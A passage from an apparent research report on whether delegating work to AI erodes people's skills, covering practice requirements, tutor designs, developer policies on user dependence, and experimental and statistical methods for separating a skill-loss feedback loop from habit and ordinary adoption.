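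With **a penalty on delegation**, the person treats each delegated task as if it had an extra error of λ, perhaps because she values her future skill or because her employer has made delegating more troublesome. The AI's work is as good as before, but she is less inclined to use it. In the earlier example, someone with a skill of 0.7 delegates a fifth of her tasks to an AI at 0.8 and becomes reliant. A λ of 0.05 is too small to prevent this. With a λ of 0.083, she is only as inclined to delegate as she would be if the AI were at about 0.65, and she recovers. If she also delegates to save effort, λ has to be large enough to outweigh that too.

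**Penalising AI work that a teacher detects** raises the error of that work from (1 − *A*)² to 1 − *A*. If *A* is 0.8, the teacher would have to detect about 40% of the AI's work to save the same person. If *A* is 0.95, even perfect detection would not be enough, because the penalty shrinks as the AI gets better. A real teacher could set a fixed penalty instead, but would still have to avoid punishing students who wrote their own work.

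Park, Kim and Han simulated a rule that requires people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. In *The enrichment paradox*, with an AI at 0.90, the results were:

| Required practice without AI | Average simulated skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule, as they emphasise, but it still leaves skill at 0.305, well under the 0.5 that they treat as resilient. Only the 40% rule results in skill above 0.5. In Huang and Vishnoi's skill equation, with Δ = 2, a person who does 20% of her tasks herself and delegates the rest settles at an even lower skill of 0.11.

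In a similar simulation, random AI failures also helped, because people had to do the work themselves. Average skill rose from 0.127 with no failures to 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. Planned practice seems clearly better than deliberate unreliability, since a manager can schedule it for a quiet afternoon. But in both simulations, every task is equally good practice. In a real office with one AI-free day a week, people might save their hard tasks for the other four days.

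*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how involved a worker must be to keep her skill when AI sometimes fails. She learns from staying involved, particularly when the AI can't do the job, and loses skill when she leaves the work to an AI that functions. For a worker less skilled than the AI, setting the paper's learning and erosion terms equal gives

*involvement needed = 1 / (1 + rπ)*

where π is the chance that the AI fails and *r* is the strength of learning relative to erosion. With *r* = 10, she needs an involvement of 0.29 (out of 1) if the AI fails a quarter of the time, 0.67 if it fails 5% of the time and 0.91 if it fails 1% of the time. This puts a formula to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

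The best-known recommendations for practice come from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines in two safety alerts, SAFO 13002 and SAFO 17007, to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand when their workload is low. Park and colleagues compare this to mandatory practice, but the alerts are advisory and set no fixed share of flying time.

Some evidence suggests that such practice matters. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with less recent practice, especially those on long-haul fleets, flew less precisely, and recent practice mattered more than the time since their original training. The study compared existing groups of pilots and did not test the recommendation. Flying by hand with the map display on would give pilots little practice at keeping track of their position,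 which Casner's pilots found harder than controlling the aircraft.

### Assistants that make people try first

An assistant can also protect practice by giving hints instead of answers. In Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, a tutor that did this avoided the harm to exam grades. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) argues that teachers should decide where in the learning process to use AI, rather than whether to allow or ban it.

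In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters if people attempt a problem before seeing an AI's explanation. Of about 1,200 participants, some had to try practice problems first, while others saw the explanation first. Explanations helped people learn more than seeing only the correct answer did, and they helped most when people had tried first. People who read the explanation first still benefited, so requiring an attempt is useful but not essential.

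Students may not choose the method that teaches them most. Kreijkes and colleagues (2025) had 405 students aged 14 and 15 study two texts by using an AI, taking notes, or both. Three days later, the students understood and remembered more if they had taken notes, with or without the AI, than if they had used only the AI. Yet most preferred the AI to note-taking and thought it was more helpful.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 adults make decisions with an AI's help. Some designs made people think for themselves, for instance by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait for the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

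These ratings suggest that people may abandon an assistant that makes them work, though neither experiment followed them long enough to find out. In the lower-edge formula, with the better AI and full skill, asking a person for an extra minute of effort first raises friction from 1 minute to 2, and the lower edge from 1.25 minutes to 2.5. She might then write her short emails herself, or open a different assistant that doesn't ask. OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025 that guides students with questions, but at launch they could switch it off at any time. The students who most want the answer are presumably the most likely to do so.

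Some designs require less effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes prompting people while they set goals and break a task into parts, then letting the AI do more of the work. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a self-reflection tool in which people report how they have used AI over the past two weeks for reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. It may help people who have formed a habit of relying on AI without noticing, but because it uses self-reports, it cannot show whether they have lost any skill.

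### What developers tell their models about dependence

Developers have reasons to build assistants that just give the answer. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) explains that users tend to prefer responses that save effort, so models trained on those preferences learn to provide them. A user's rating of one response is weak evidence of what she will be able to do a year later. Liu and colleagues call this a form of misalignment, in which an assistant optimised for immediate helpfulness undermines people's abilities in the long run.

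The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Under it, Claude should act differently if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, about supporting users' ties to the wider world and not encouraging emotional reliance. That section deals with companionship and loneliness, but a person could lose her writing skills without becoming emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

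Under Anthropic's test, the user keeps the right to get what she asked for. An adult who wants a polite note declining a meeting has not asked for a writing lesson, and an assistant that insisted on giving her one would be annoying and condescending. It would also often be wrong about her, since she might be a novelist in a hurry rather than a student avoiding practice.

The test of whether users would endorse their reliance on AI if they thought about it is hard to apply when they lose skill gradually. Someone who delegates her emails would probably endorse delegating each one, because no single email noticeably affects her skill. She might not endorse delegating ten thousand, but an assistant that sees one conversation at a time can't judge the total. Even if it could, the evidence that she would lose skill is too uncertain to justify overruling her.

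Asking her once which skills she wants to practise would be less intrusive. She could tell the assistant to do her expenses and scheduling without comment, but to give her only hints in French or statistics. This leaves the choice with her and lets her make it when she isn't in a hurry, but she has to know in advance which skills she will miss.

### Getting back out

Someone who relies heavily on AI may not be able to recover by cutting down a little. Becker and Murphy's theory implies that people end strong addictions only by stopping abruptly, and the two-equation model suggests something similar for delegation. After 6 time units with the AI at 0.8, the person in the earlier example had a skill of 0.46 and delegated 64% of her tasks. If she cuts this to 20%, she is still on the reliant side of the boundary and will drift back to heavy reliance. If she gives up AI completely, she reaches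 a skill of 0.8 after about 4.7 time units. She could then delegate 5% of her tasks without drifting back.

AI's advantage may also have to shrink more than people expect before they stop using it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) treats lost skill as a barrier to switching back. If the price of an AI doubled, a person who had kept her skill might return to writing her own reports, while one who had lost it would keep paying for the AI. Heavy use could therefore continue under conditions that would not have led anyone to start.

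Widespread AI use gives people a reason to rely on it less. If everyone applies for jobs with similar AI-written letters, each letter impresses employers less, and a person gains more by writing her own. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) calls this effect crowding and finds that people get locked into AI use when the effect of losing skill is stronger than crowding. In that model, making AI's output more varied can make heavy use harder to reverse, because it reduces crowding.

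*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) models how firms can get stuck too. A firm with low-skilled workers finds it best to design jobs around automation, and those jobs teach the workers little. Training alone may fail because the workers return to jobs where they can't use what they learned. Redesigning the jobs may also fail if nobody has the skill to do them. In the model, the firm has to improve skills and job design together, by enough to get past the tipping point.

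## How to tell the loop from ordinary adoption

Suppose a company's staff hand twice as many emails to AI this year as last year. Retraining might help if they have lost skill, but it would waste their time if the company has just bought a better assistant. The company can't tell which has happened from usage records, because lost skill is only one of several possible reasons for the rise.

### Other reasons for rising use

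The simplest alternative explanation is that AI has become better, cheaper or easier to access. Under the lower-edge formula, any of these changes can lead people to delegate simpler tasks even if their skills haven't declined.

A new tool also takes time to spread. Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, described the process with one equation. With *F* as the share of people who have adopted a product so far, the share who adopt it in a year is about

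*(0.03 + 0.38F) × (1 − F)*

In a standard model of adoption, people who don't yet have a product adopt it at a yearly rate of 0.03 + 0.38*F*, where *F* is the share of people who already have it. The 0.03 represents people who adopt it on their own, and the 0.38*F* represents people who copy existing users. Both numbers are averages across many products from a 1990 review by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann. With these values, 9% of people have the product after two years, 44% after six and 65% after eight, which makes an S-shaped curve. Total use grows fivefold between the second and sixth years even if each person's use stays the same. Accelerating growth may therefore come from imitation, which is also a reinforcing loop but involves no loss of skill.

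People who join late may also differ from those who joined early, as when Anthropic's advertising brought in users with simpler questions. Existing users, meanwhile, get better at using AI. Once someone has learned to describe a task in one line, handing it over takes less effort, so smaller tasks become worth delegating.

Other people's expectations matter as well. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to work for four days without AI chatbots. One graduate student said that even his professor now told him to use one to get paperwork over with. Another said she used to wonder why anyone would ask an AI something so trivial, but no longer saw a line between what you can and can't ask. That sounds like a falling delegation threshold, but she attributed it to AI being everywhere, not to any loss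 of ability.

Finally, people may form a habit of using AI while keeping all their skill. This is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because past use causes later use in both habit and the feedback loop.

The table shows what each explanation predicts in four situations. "Retraining" means practice that restores lost skill, so it should have little effect if people haven't lost any.

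| Explanation | AI version frozen | After weeks without AI | After retraining | Across task complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI got better or cheaper | Use stops rising | Returns at once | Little change | Grows wherever the AI or its price improved |
| The tool spread | Total rises, then levels off; each user's stays flat | Returns at once | Little change | Each user's mix stays the same |
| New users differ | Average shifts as people join; each user's stays flat | Returns at once | Little change | Average changes; each user's mix doesn't |
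| People learned to use AI | Rises, then levels off | Returns almost at once | Little change | Spreads to harder tasks and to easier ones |
| Employers required it | Follows the rule | Returns with the rule | Little change | Grows only in the work the rule covers |
| Habit without skill loss | Rises, then levels off | Starts lower, climbs back | Little change | Spreads to easy tasks of many kinds |
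| Delegation feedback loop | Rises while unaided ability falls | Starts lower if people practised meanwhile | Falls | Spreads to easier tasks of the kind people stopped practising |

Freezing the AI version rules out the first explanation, provided the app stays the same too. A new reply button would make the AI easier to use even if the model didn't change.

A period without AI does little to distinguish the loop from habit. If a person writes her own emails for a month, she gets practice and her habit of opening the assistant weakens, so she should delegate less afterwards under either explanation. The complexity of the tasks she delegates is a better guide. If she has lost skill at writing emails, she should delegate shorter emails than before but handle her budgets as she did. A habit of turning to the assistant could lead her to delegate more of both.

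### Changed people and different people

Someone who delegated a lot last month will probably delegate a lot this month. Past delegation may have changed her, which economists call state dependence. Or she may always have been more inclined to delegate than other people, which would be a fixed difference between people. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) studies the same problem in married women's employment. Women who had worked before were more likely to be working now, which could be because work had changed their prospects or because some women had always been more likely to work.

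Heckman explains the distinction with urns. Each person has an urn of red and black balls. For each task, she draws a ball, delegates the task if the ball is red, and puts the ball back. If half the people have urns that are 80% red and the other half have urns that are 20% red, someone who delegated her last task has a 68% chance of delegating the next, compared with 32% for someone who did her last task herself. Past delegation predicts future delegation well, even though delegating does not change anyone's urn.

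In another of his schemes, everyone starts with the same urn, and drawing a red ball, which represents a delegation, adds more red balls, so each delegation actually makes the next more likely. Eliav's loop requires delegation to work this way.

Records that follow the same people over time can help to distinguish the loop from ordinary adoption. If a person's rate of delegation stays level for years, delegating is not making that person delegate more. A common mistake is to pool many people's records without giving each person their own baseline. In Heckman's data on women's employment, failing to allow properly for differences between women "dramatically" overstated the effect of past work on present employment. Once he allowed for those differences, past work still mattered for women beyond their childbearing years, but its effect on younger women looked weak.

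Even unlimited records of people's choices can fail to distinguish the loop from fixed differences between people. Suppose each person draws a ball from an urn before each task, doing the task herself if the ball is red and delegating it if the ball is black. In one scheme, everyone starts with one ball of each colour, and after each draw she puts the ball back along with another of the same colour. Doing a task herself then makes a person more likely to do the next one, as practice does in the loop. In the other scheme, each person's urn never changes, but the urns are spread evenly from all black to all red. After one delegation, the chance of another is two thirds in both schemes. In fact, any given sequence of choices is equally likely under either scheme, so a researcher can't tell them apart by observation, however long she watches. She has to intervene and decide at random who delegates.

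*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) has the problem Heckman describes. People with more experience of AI stuck more closely to its suggestions when they wrote stories with it. The paper's interpretation is that familiarity increases trust and reliance, but it is just as possible that people who liked AI's suggestions had used it more. Most participants either relied heavily on the suggestions or used them little. These two clusters resemble the two stable states in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but people with settled tastes would form the same clusters.

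Random assignment can show that past delegation affects later delegation (state dependence), but either habit or lost skill could produce that effect. To show that lost skill is responsible, researchers also have to change people's skill and test whether they then delegate more or less.

### An experiment that would separate them

The following experiment would do both:

1. Recruit people who do similar work, such as answering customers' emails. Train them all to the same standard of unaided writing, and teach them all to use the AI, so that later differences can't come from learning how to prompt it.
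2. Pick half of them at random to have AI at work for several months. The others work without it.
3. Give people in both groups no-AI probes at random times, and have the answers marked by someone who doesn't know which group wrote them.
4. Give everyone the same frozen model and let them choose, task by task, whether to use it. The tasks range from trivial to difficult, which reveals each person's lower edge.
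5. Retrain a random half of each group in unaided writing. The rest spend the same number of hours away from the AI on something unrelated.
6. Offer everyone the same model and the same range of tasks again.

Retraining also keeps people away from the assistant, which could itself weaken a habit of using it. In step 5, the other half therefore does an unrelated activity, so that both halves spend equal time away from the assistant but only one gets the practice.

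If the loop is operating, people who had AI should have a lower edge at step 4, and retraining should raise it again. If habit is the cause, they should also have a lower edge, but retraining should not raise it. The table shows invented results for step 6, calculated from the lower-edge formula using the better AI from the earlier examples. In the loop row, people have lost a tenth of their skill through using AI, and retraining restores it.

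| What is true | Had AI, not retrained | Had AI, retrained | No AI, not retrained | No AI, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | 1.10 min | 1.25 min | 1.25 min | 1.25 min |
| Habit without skill loss | 1.10 min | 1.10 min | 1.25 min | 1.25 min |
| No skill loss, but training makes everyone better | 1.25 min | 1.41 min | 1.25 min | 1.41 min |

The bottom row shows why a researcher also needs to retrain people who never had AI. Without that comparison, she might see the edge rise from 1.25 to 1.41 minutes and conclude that retraining had restored lost skill, when it had only made competent writers better.

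Retraining could also work by restoring people's confidence. To check this, the researcher could tell some of the people who were not retrained how well they had done on the probes. If that alone raised their edge as much as retraining did, lack of confidence would be the more likely cause.

The same experiment would give an estimate of the loop gain. Suppose that AI access raises people's delegation share by 30 percentage points and lowers their skill by 0.06. Each unit of delegation then lowers skill by 0.2 units. Suppose also that retraining raises skill by 0.05 and lowers the delegation share by 4 points, or 0.8 units of delegation for each unit of skill. The gain is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which would be a real but weak loop that adds about 19% to delegation. The estimate would cover only the months of the experiment, and the gain could be larger if the loss of skill builds up over years.

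Researchers have done something like steps 2 and 3, compressed into about a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students learned something with AI either allowed or forbidden, and about a week later they all took a ten-question test and wrote an essay without AI. Because nobody could use AI in the second session, the experiment couldn't show whether the students who had used it before would now choose it more often.

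#### How long it would have to run

A habit can show up within minutes, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but an established skill may take months or years to fade. A six-week study could easily detect habit but miss skill loss, leading readers to conclude wrongly that habit is the only effect. Eliav's proposed three to five years would be safer but slow, and any AI kept unchanged from the start would be badly out of date by the end.

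Teaching people a new skill first would shorten the wait, since a recently learned skill probably fades sooner. It would also ensure that everyone had the skill at the start, so any later deficit would be a loss of skill rather than a failure to learn it. But the result might not apply to someone who has written reports for twenty years.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up an experiment in which 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Neither group reported a measurable rise in dependency in that time. A year later, the researchers surveyed 114 of them. Those who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, such as escape or company, now reported more problematic use, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives.

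The year-long gap is useful, but the follow-up can't show that use became a problem during that year, because the researchers measured problematic use only at the end. The people with strong motives may already have had the problem a year earlier. The study also concerned social and emotional conversations, so it has little bearing on whether people lose a skill.

Frequent probes create their own problem because each one gives participants practice. If one task in ten is a probe, the experiment has imposed the 10% practice rule that Park and colleagues simulated as a remedy. Testing a different random third of the participants each time would reduce this problem.

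#### How many people it would need

If AI access lowers scores on the no-AI probes by a fifth of a standard deviation, a researcher needs about 780 people, split evenly between two groups, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether retraining has a bigger effect on people who had AI means comparing two differences, so it takes four times as many people, about 3,100, to detect an effect of the same size. Testing everyone at the start and adjusting for those scores could roughly halve the number needed.

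Averages may also hide the people whose losses matter most. If a fifth of users lose half a standard deviation of skill and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting a loss that small takes four times as many people as detecting a loss of a fifth of a standard deviation.

The choice of AI matters too. If people have lost 5% of their skill, the lower edge in the earlier example falls by five seconds for the better AI (from 1.25 minutes to 1.17) and by 23 seconds for the early AI (from 4 minutes to 3.62). An experimenter might therefore do better with a slightly inconvenient assistant, since people give a very convenient one nearly every task whatever their skill.

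Researchers can't easily keep a comparison group away from AI. In the six-month trial in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, workers who didn't get the company's AI tool could still use ChatGPT or other chatbots. Suppose the AI group delegates 40% of its tasks and the comparison group delegates 20%. The gap in how much the two groups practise is then half what the researchers intended, and they need about four times as many people to detect its effect.

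Dropout can make AI appear to harm skills when it doesn't. One student in Oh and colleagues' study said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People like her are the most likely to leave a group that has to work without AI. If 20 people in a group of 100 have a skill of 0.5 and the other 80 have a skill of 0.8, the average is 0.74. If half of the weaker ones leave, the average rises to 0.77. A comparison group that loses these people will therefore look more skilled than an initially identical AI group that keeps them.

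Suh and colleagues reached 78% of one group and 75% of the other after a year, which suggests that dropout can be kept fairly even between groups. But even when similar numbers leave, the people who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other, so researchers should compare their starting scores. Paying participants most of their fee at the end and promising the comparison group AI access afterwards would give people a reason to stay.

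### Estimating the model from records

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to fit their two-equation model to a single person's records. They divide time into windows in which she does many similar tasks. For each window, the researcher needs the share she delegated and the average error in the work she did herself. Her skill is 1 minus the square root of that error. They illustrate the method with invented data for 50 tasks in each of four windows:

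| Measure | First window | Second window | Third window | Fourth window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated skill | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Share delegated | 20% | 24% | 30% | 38% |
| Average error in unaided work | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.160 |

The AI's average error on such tasks is 0.04, so its skill is 0.80.

The next step is to estimate Δ, which sets how fast unused skill fades. Between the first two windows, the model expects practice to add

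*s(1 − s)²(1 − p) = 0.7 × 0.09 × 0.8 ≈ 0.050*

to her skill. Her skill fell by 0.020 instead, so disuse must have cost her 0.070. In the model, disuse costs Δ × *ps*²(1 − *s*), which here is Δ × 0.0294. Dividing 0.070 by 0.0294 gives a Δ of about 2.4. The later pairs of windows give 2.6 and 2.2, and the line that best fits all three has a Δ of 2.38. A similar calculation compares the rise in her delegation with the gap between her errors and the AI's, and gives about 4.6 for κ, the speed at which she adjusts.

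With these numbers, the saddle is at a skill of 0.80 and a delegation share of 0.096. At a skill of 0.70, the tipping boundary is at most 0.096. She began with a delegation share of 0.20, which is above the boundary, so the model predicts that she will become fully reliant.

A good fit would be weak evidence for the loop, because the model assumes that practice always improves people until they are perfect and so treats a lack of improvement as forgetting. If her skill had stayed at 0.70 in every window while her delegation rose as in the table, the same formula would give a Δ of 1.26, and a writer who had simply reached her limit would seem to be losing skill. The calculation also uses an assumed value for how much she learns from practice in one window, whether the window is a week or a month. Records from people without AI would show how fast they learn.

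The estimate of κ can't rule out the rival explanations either. It is positive whenever a person who does worse work than the AI delegates more over time, even if she does so because her employer told her to or because her colleagues had started.

#### Why her own choice of unaided tasks misleads

The most serious problem is that people choose which tasks to keep. Suppose half of a woman's emails are routine and half are delicate, and her average error is 0.04 on the routine ones and 0.16 on the delicate ones. Across all of them her error is 0.10, which gives an estimated skill of 0.68. If she starts delegating the delicate emails and her ability doesn't change, the estimate still rises to 0.80, because her unaided work is now all routine. If she delegates the routine ones instead, it falls to 0.60.

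If a person hands over whatever she finds hard, her results on the tasks she still does herself could improve even as she loses skill, and they could seem to decline if she hands over only trivial work. Huang and Vishnoi accept that self-chosen tasks can't establish skill, and recommend testing people without AI on tasks drawn at random from the same kind of work.

#### Three predictions

The first prediction is that people above the fitted boundary will delegate more and lose skill, while those below it will delegate less and improve. AI use that has been rising may keep rising for a while, whatever the cause, so the model should have to predict a person's later skill better than a straight line through their earlier scores does.

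The second, more distinctive prediction is that a small early change should make a large difference later for people close to the boundary. Delaying their access to AI by a few weeks, or requiring a little unaided practice, should move some of them from lasting reliance to lasting skill. None of the ordinary explanations for rising use implies this, and a researcher can test it by delaying access for a random half of participants.

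Third, better AI should lower the boundary, so that people with the same skill and habits become reliant on a strong system but not on a weak one. Greater use of a better model proves little by itself, because people who had lost no skill would also use it more. The researcher would also have to show that the groups' unaided ability diverged.

Huang and Vishnoi also say it would count against their mechanism if a person's side of the boundary didn't predict her later unaided performance, if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled, or if changes in AI capability didn't move the boundary as predicted.

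### Outages, bans and new releases

Events outside researchers' control sometimes take AI away from people, and studying these events is cheaper than running an experiment. In November 2025, for example, a breakdown at the internet company Cloudflare interrupted ChatGPT along with many other services. Workers don't choose when an outage happens, so it can serve as an unplanned test of how they work without AI.

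The call-centre study that Yao cites used outages in this way, and the speed workers maintained without their assistant is evidence against a large loss of skill in that job. But an outage of a few hours is too short to retrain anyone, and the workers' speed doesn't show whether they relied on the assistant more once it came back.

Outages also measure ability poorly when people can wait for them to end. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study put tasks off until the four days were over, or accepted lower quality. One participant, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided they didn't have to be perfect. If a researcher had tracked participants' AI use afterwards, it could have jumped because of the backlog alone. Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had organised their work around AI, not that they had lost skill.

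A ban lasts longer. The Italian data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. If they had lost the ability to work without ChatGPT, we might expect the slump to have lasted longer. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that use of tools to get around the block rose, so some of the recovery may have come from people who were using ChatGPT again. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, so there had been little time to lose skills.

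Model releases can help tell the loop from ordinary adoption. If people's use jumps in the week a model comes out and stays flat until the next release, better AI is the obvious explanation. If their use also climbs steadily between releases, something else is contributing, but it could be learning, habit or pressure from an employer as easily as lost skill. Among the competitive programmers Yao studied, the timing of the shift in practice styles didn't closely match the release of GitHub Copilot in 2021 or ChatGPT in 2022, which makes it harder to attribute the shift to AI at all.

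A new model reaches everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. A company that gave the model to half its staff a few months early would learn much more, as long as it also tested how well both halves worked without AI.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment of this general kind, in which Alibaba gave customer service agents access to an AI assistant. Weaker agents became faster and gave better service, while top performers' service got worse. Top performers used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it, and the paper concludes that over-reliance is an unlikely cause of their decline, though it might look like deskilling. Weaker agents used the assistant more, which would fit the last link of the loop, but they were presumably weaker before it arrived.

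### Repeated surveys

Surveys are the cheapest way to follow people for years, but small differences in how a question is asked can change the results. Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they would use ChatGPT for the triangle problem and whether they had used it. The share who said they would use it rose 29 percentage points, from 10.5% in the first wave to 39.1% in the third, but the share who reported having used it rose only 17 points.

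The number of waves also matters, because a rise between two waves can look like a strong trend towards delegation and then largely reverse. The share who went straight from thinking about a hard problem to asking ChatGPT rose from 4.8% in the first wave to 25.7% in the second. By the third, it had fallen to 8.7%, and more people were searching the internet before they turned to ChatGPT.

A survey could do better by asking the same people about the same tasks each time, so that each person has her own baseline, as Heckman recommends. It would still need to have them do a few tasks without AI, since someone who feels less able may not actually be less able.

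### Paying people to stop

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for habit by using a temporary payment instead of a ban. They recruited about 2,000 American adults (1,933, according to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026)) and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They kept recording after the payments stopped.

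| Period | Difference from people who were not paid |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes a day less |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes a day less |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day less |

About a third of the reduction in app use remained after the payments ended, and about a fifth remained in the final period. Because the payments were randomly assigned, fixed differences between people can't explain this. Using the apps less had made people want to use them less, which is state dependence.

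Participants also predicted quite accurately how much less they would use the apps afterwards. Yet when they learned that payments were coming, they hardly cut down beforehand. Their response was about 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for people who act on what they know about their habits. People who delegate might similarly foresee losing skill and carry on regardless.

Allcott and colleagues caution that they ran the study early in the coronavirus pandemic, with volunteers who were not representative of American adults. A larger problem with applying the result to AI is that avoiding Instagram takes little skill. The lasting reduction is still good evidence of habit, and suggests that people could likewise keep using AI out of habit after their original reasons are gone.

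The same method could easily be applied to AI delegation. A researcher could pay people to write their own emails for three weeks, stop paying, and then record how many they delegated. If they still wrote more of their own than before the payments, their earlier delegation must have been partly due to past delegation. Testing whether skill was involved would require measuring their unaided writing before and after the three weeks. The researcher could also check whether they delegated fewer budgets and travel plans, which they had not practised. A reduction only in emails would suggest a change in skill, or in confidence in that skill, while a reduction across all three tasks would look more like a broken habit.

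No study of AI seems to have done this. The study by Oh and colleagues comes closest, but they paid ten people to take part in a four-day withdrawal and didn't track their use or skill afterwards.

### Results that would refute the loop

The loop fails if any of its links fails. If people who had AI for a year do as well on tests without AI as people who went without it, they have lost no ability, and any increase in their delegation has another cause. If they do worse on the tests but delegate the same tasks as the other group when both are offered the same model, their lost ability isn't making them delegate. If retraining restores their ability but they go on delegating the same easy tasks, habit explains their use better than lost ability does.

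The claim that people tip into one of two lasting states needs a separate test, because a feedback loop can exist and still settle at a moderate level of delegation. A researcher could start equally skilled people at very different levels, then let them choose how much to delegate to the same AI model, kept unchanged throughout. If their levels drifted together, there would be no sign of a tipping point in the range tested. If their levels stayed apart or moved further apart for a year or more, the claim would look much more plausible.

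Some results that seem to count against the loop would not refute it. People might use AI less because its price rose, or average skill might hold steady because most people never delegated much. A result for colonoscopy wouldn't show whether the loop occurs in letter writing, since people seem to lose skills separately. A small study that finds no effect is also weak evidence against the loop. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for example, had results compatible with a modest loss of skill.

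A large study could still show that the loop is too weak to matter much. Suppose it showed that each unit of delegation lowers skill by at most 0.3 units, and that each unit of lost skill increases delegation by at most 0.5 units. The loop's gain, which is the product of the two, would then be at most 0.15, and the feedback would add at most about 18% to what people would delegate anyway. Someone who would delegate 20% of her tasks for convenience alone would end up delegating less than 24%.
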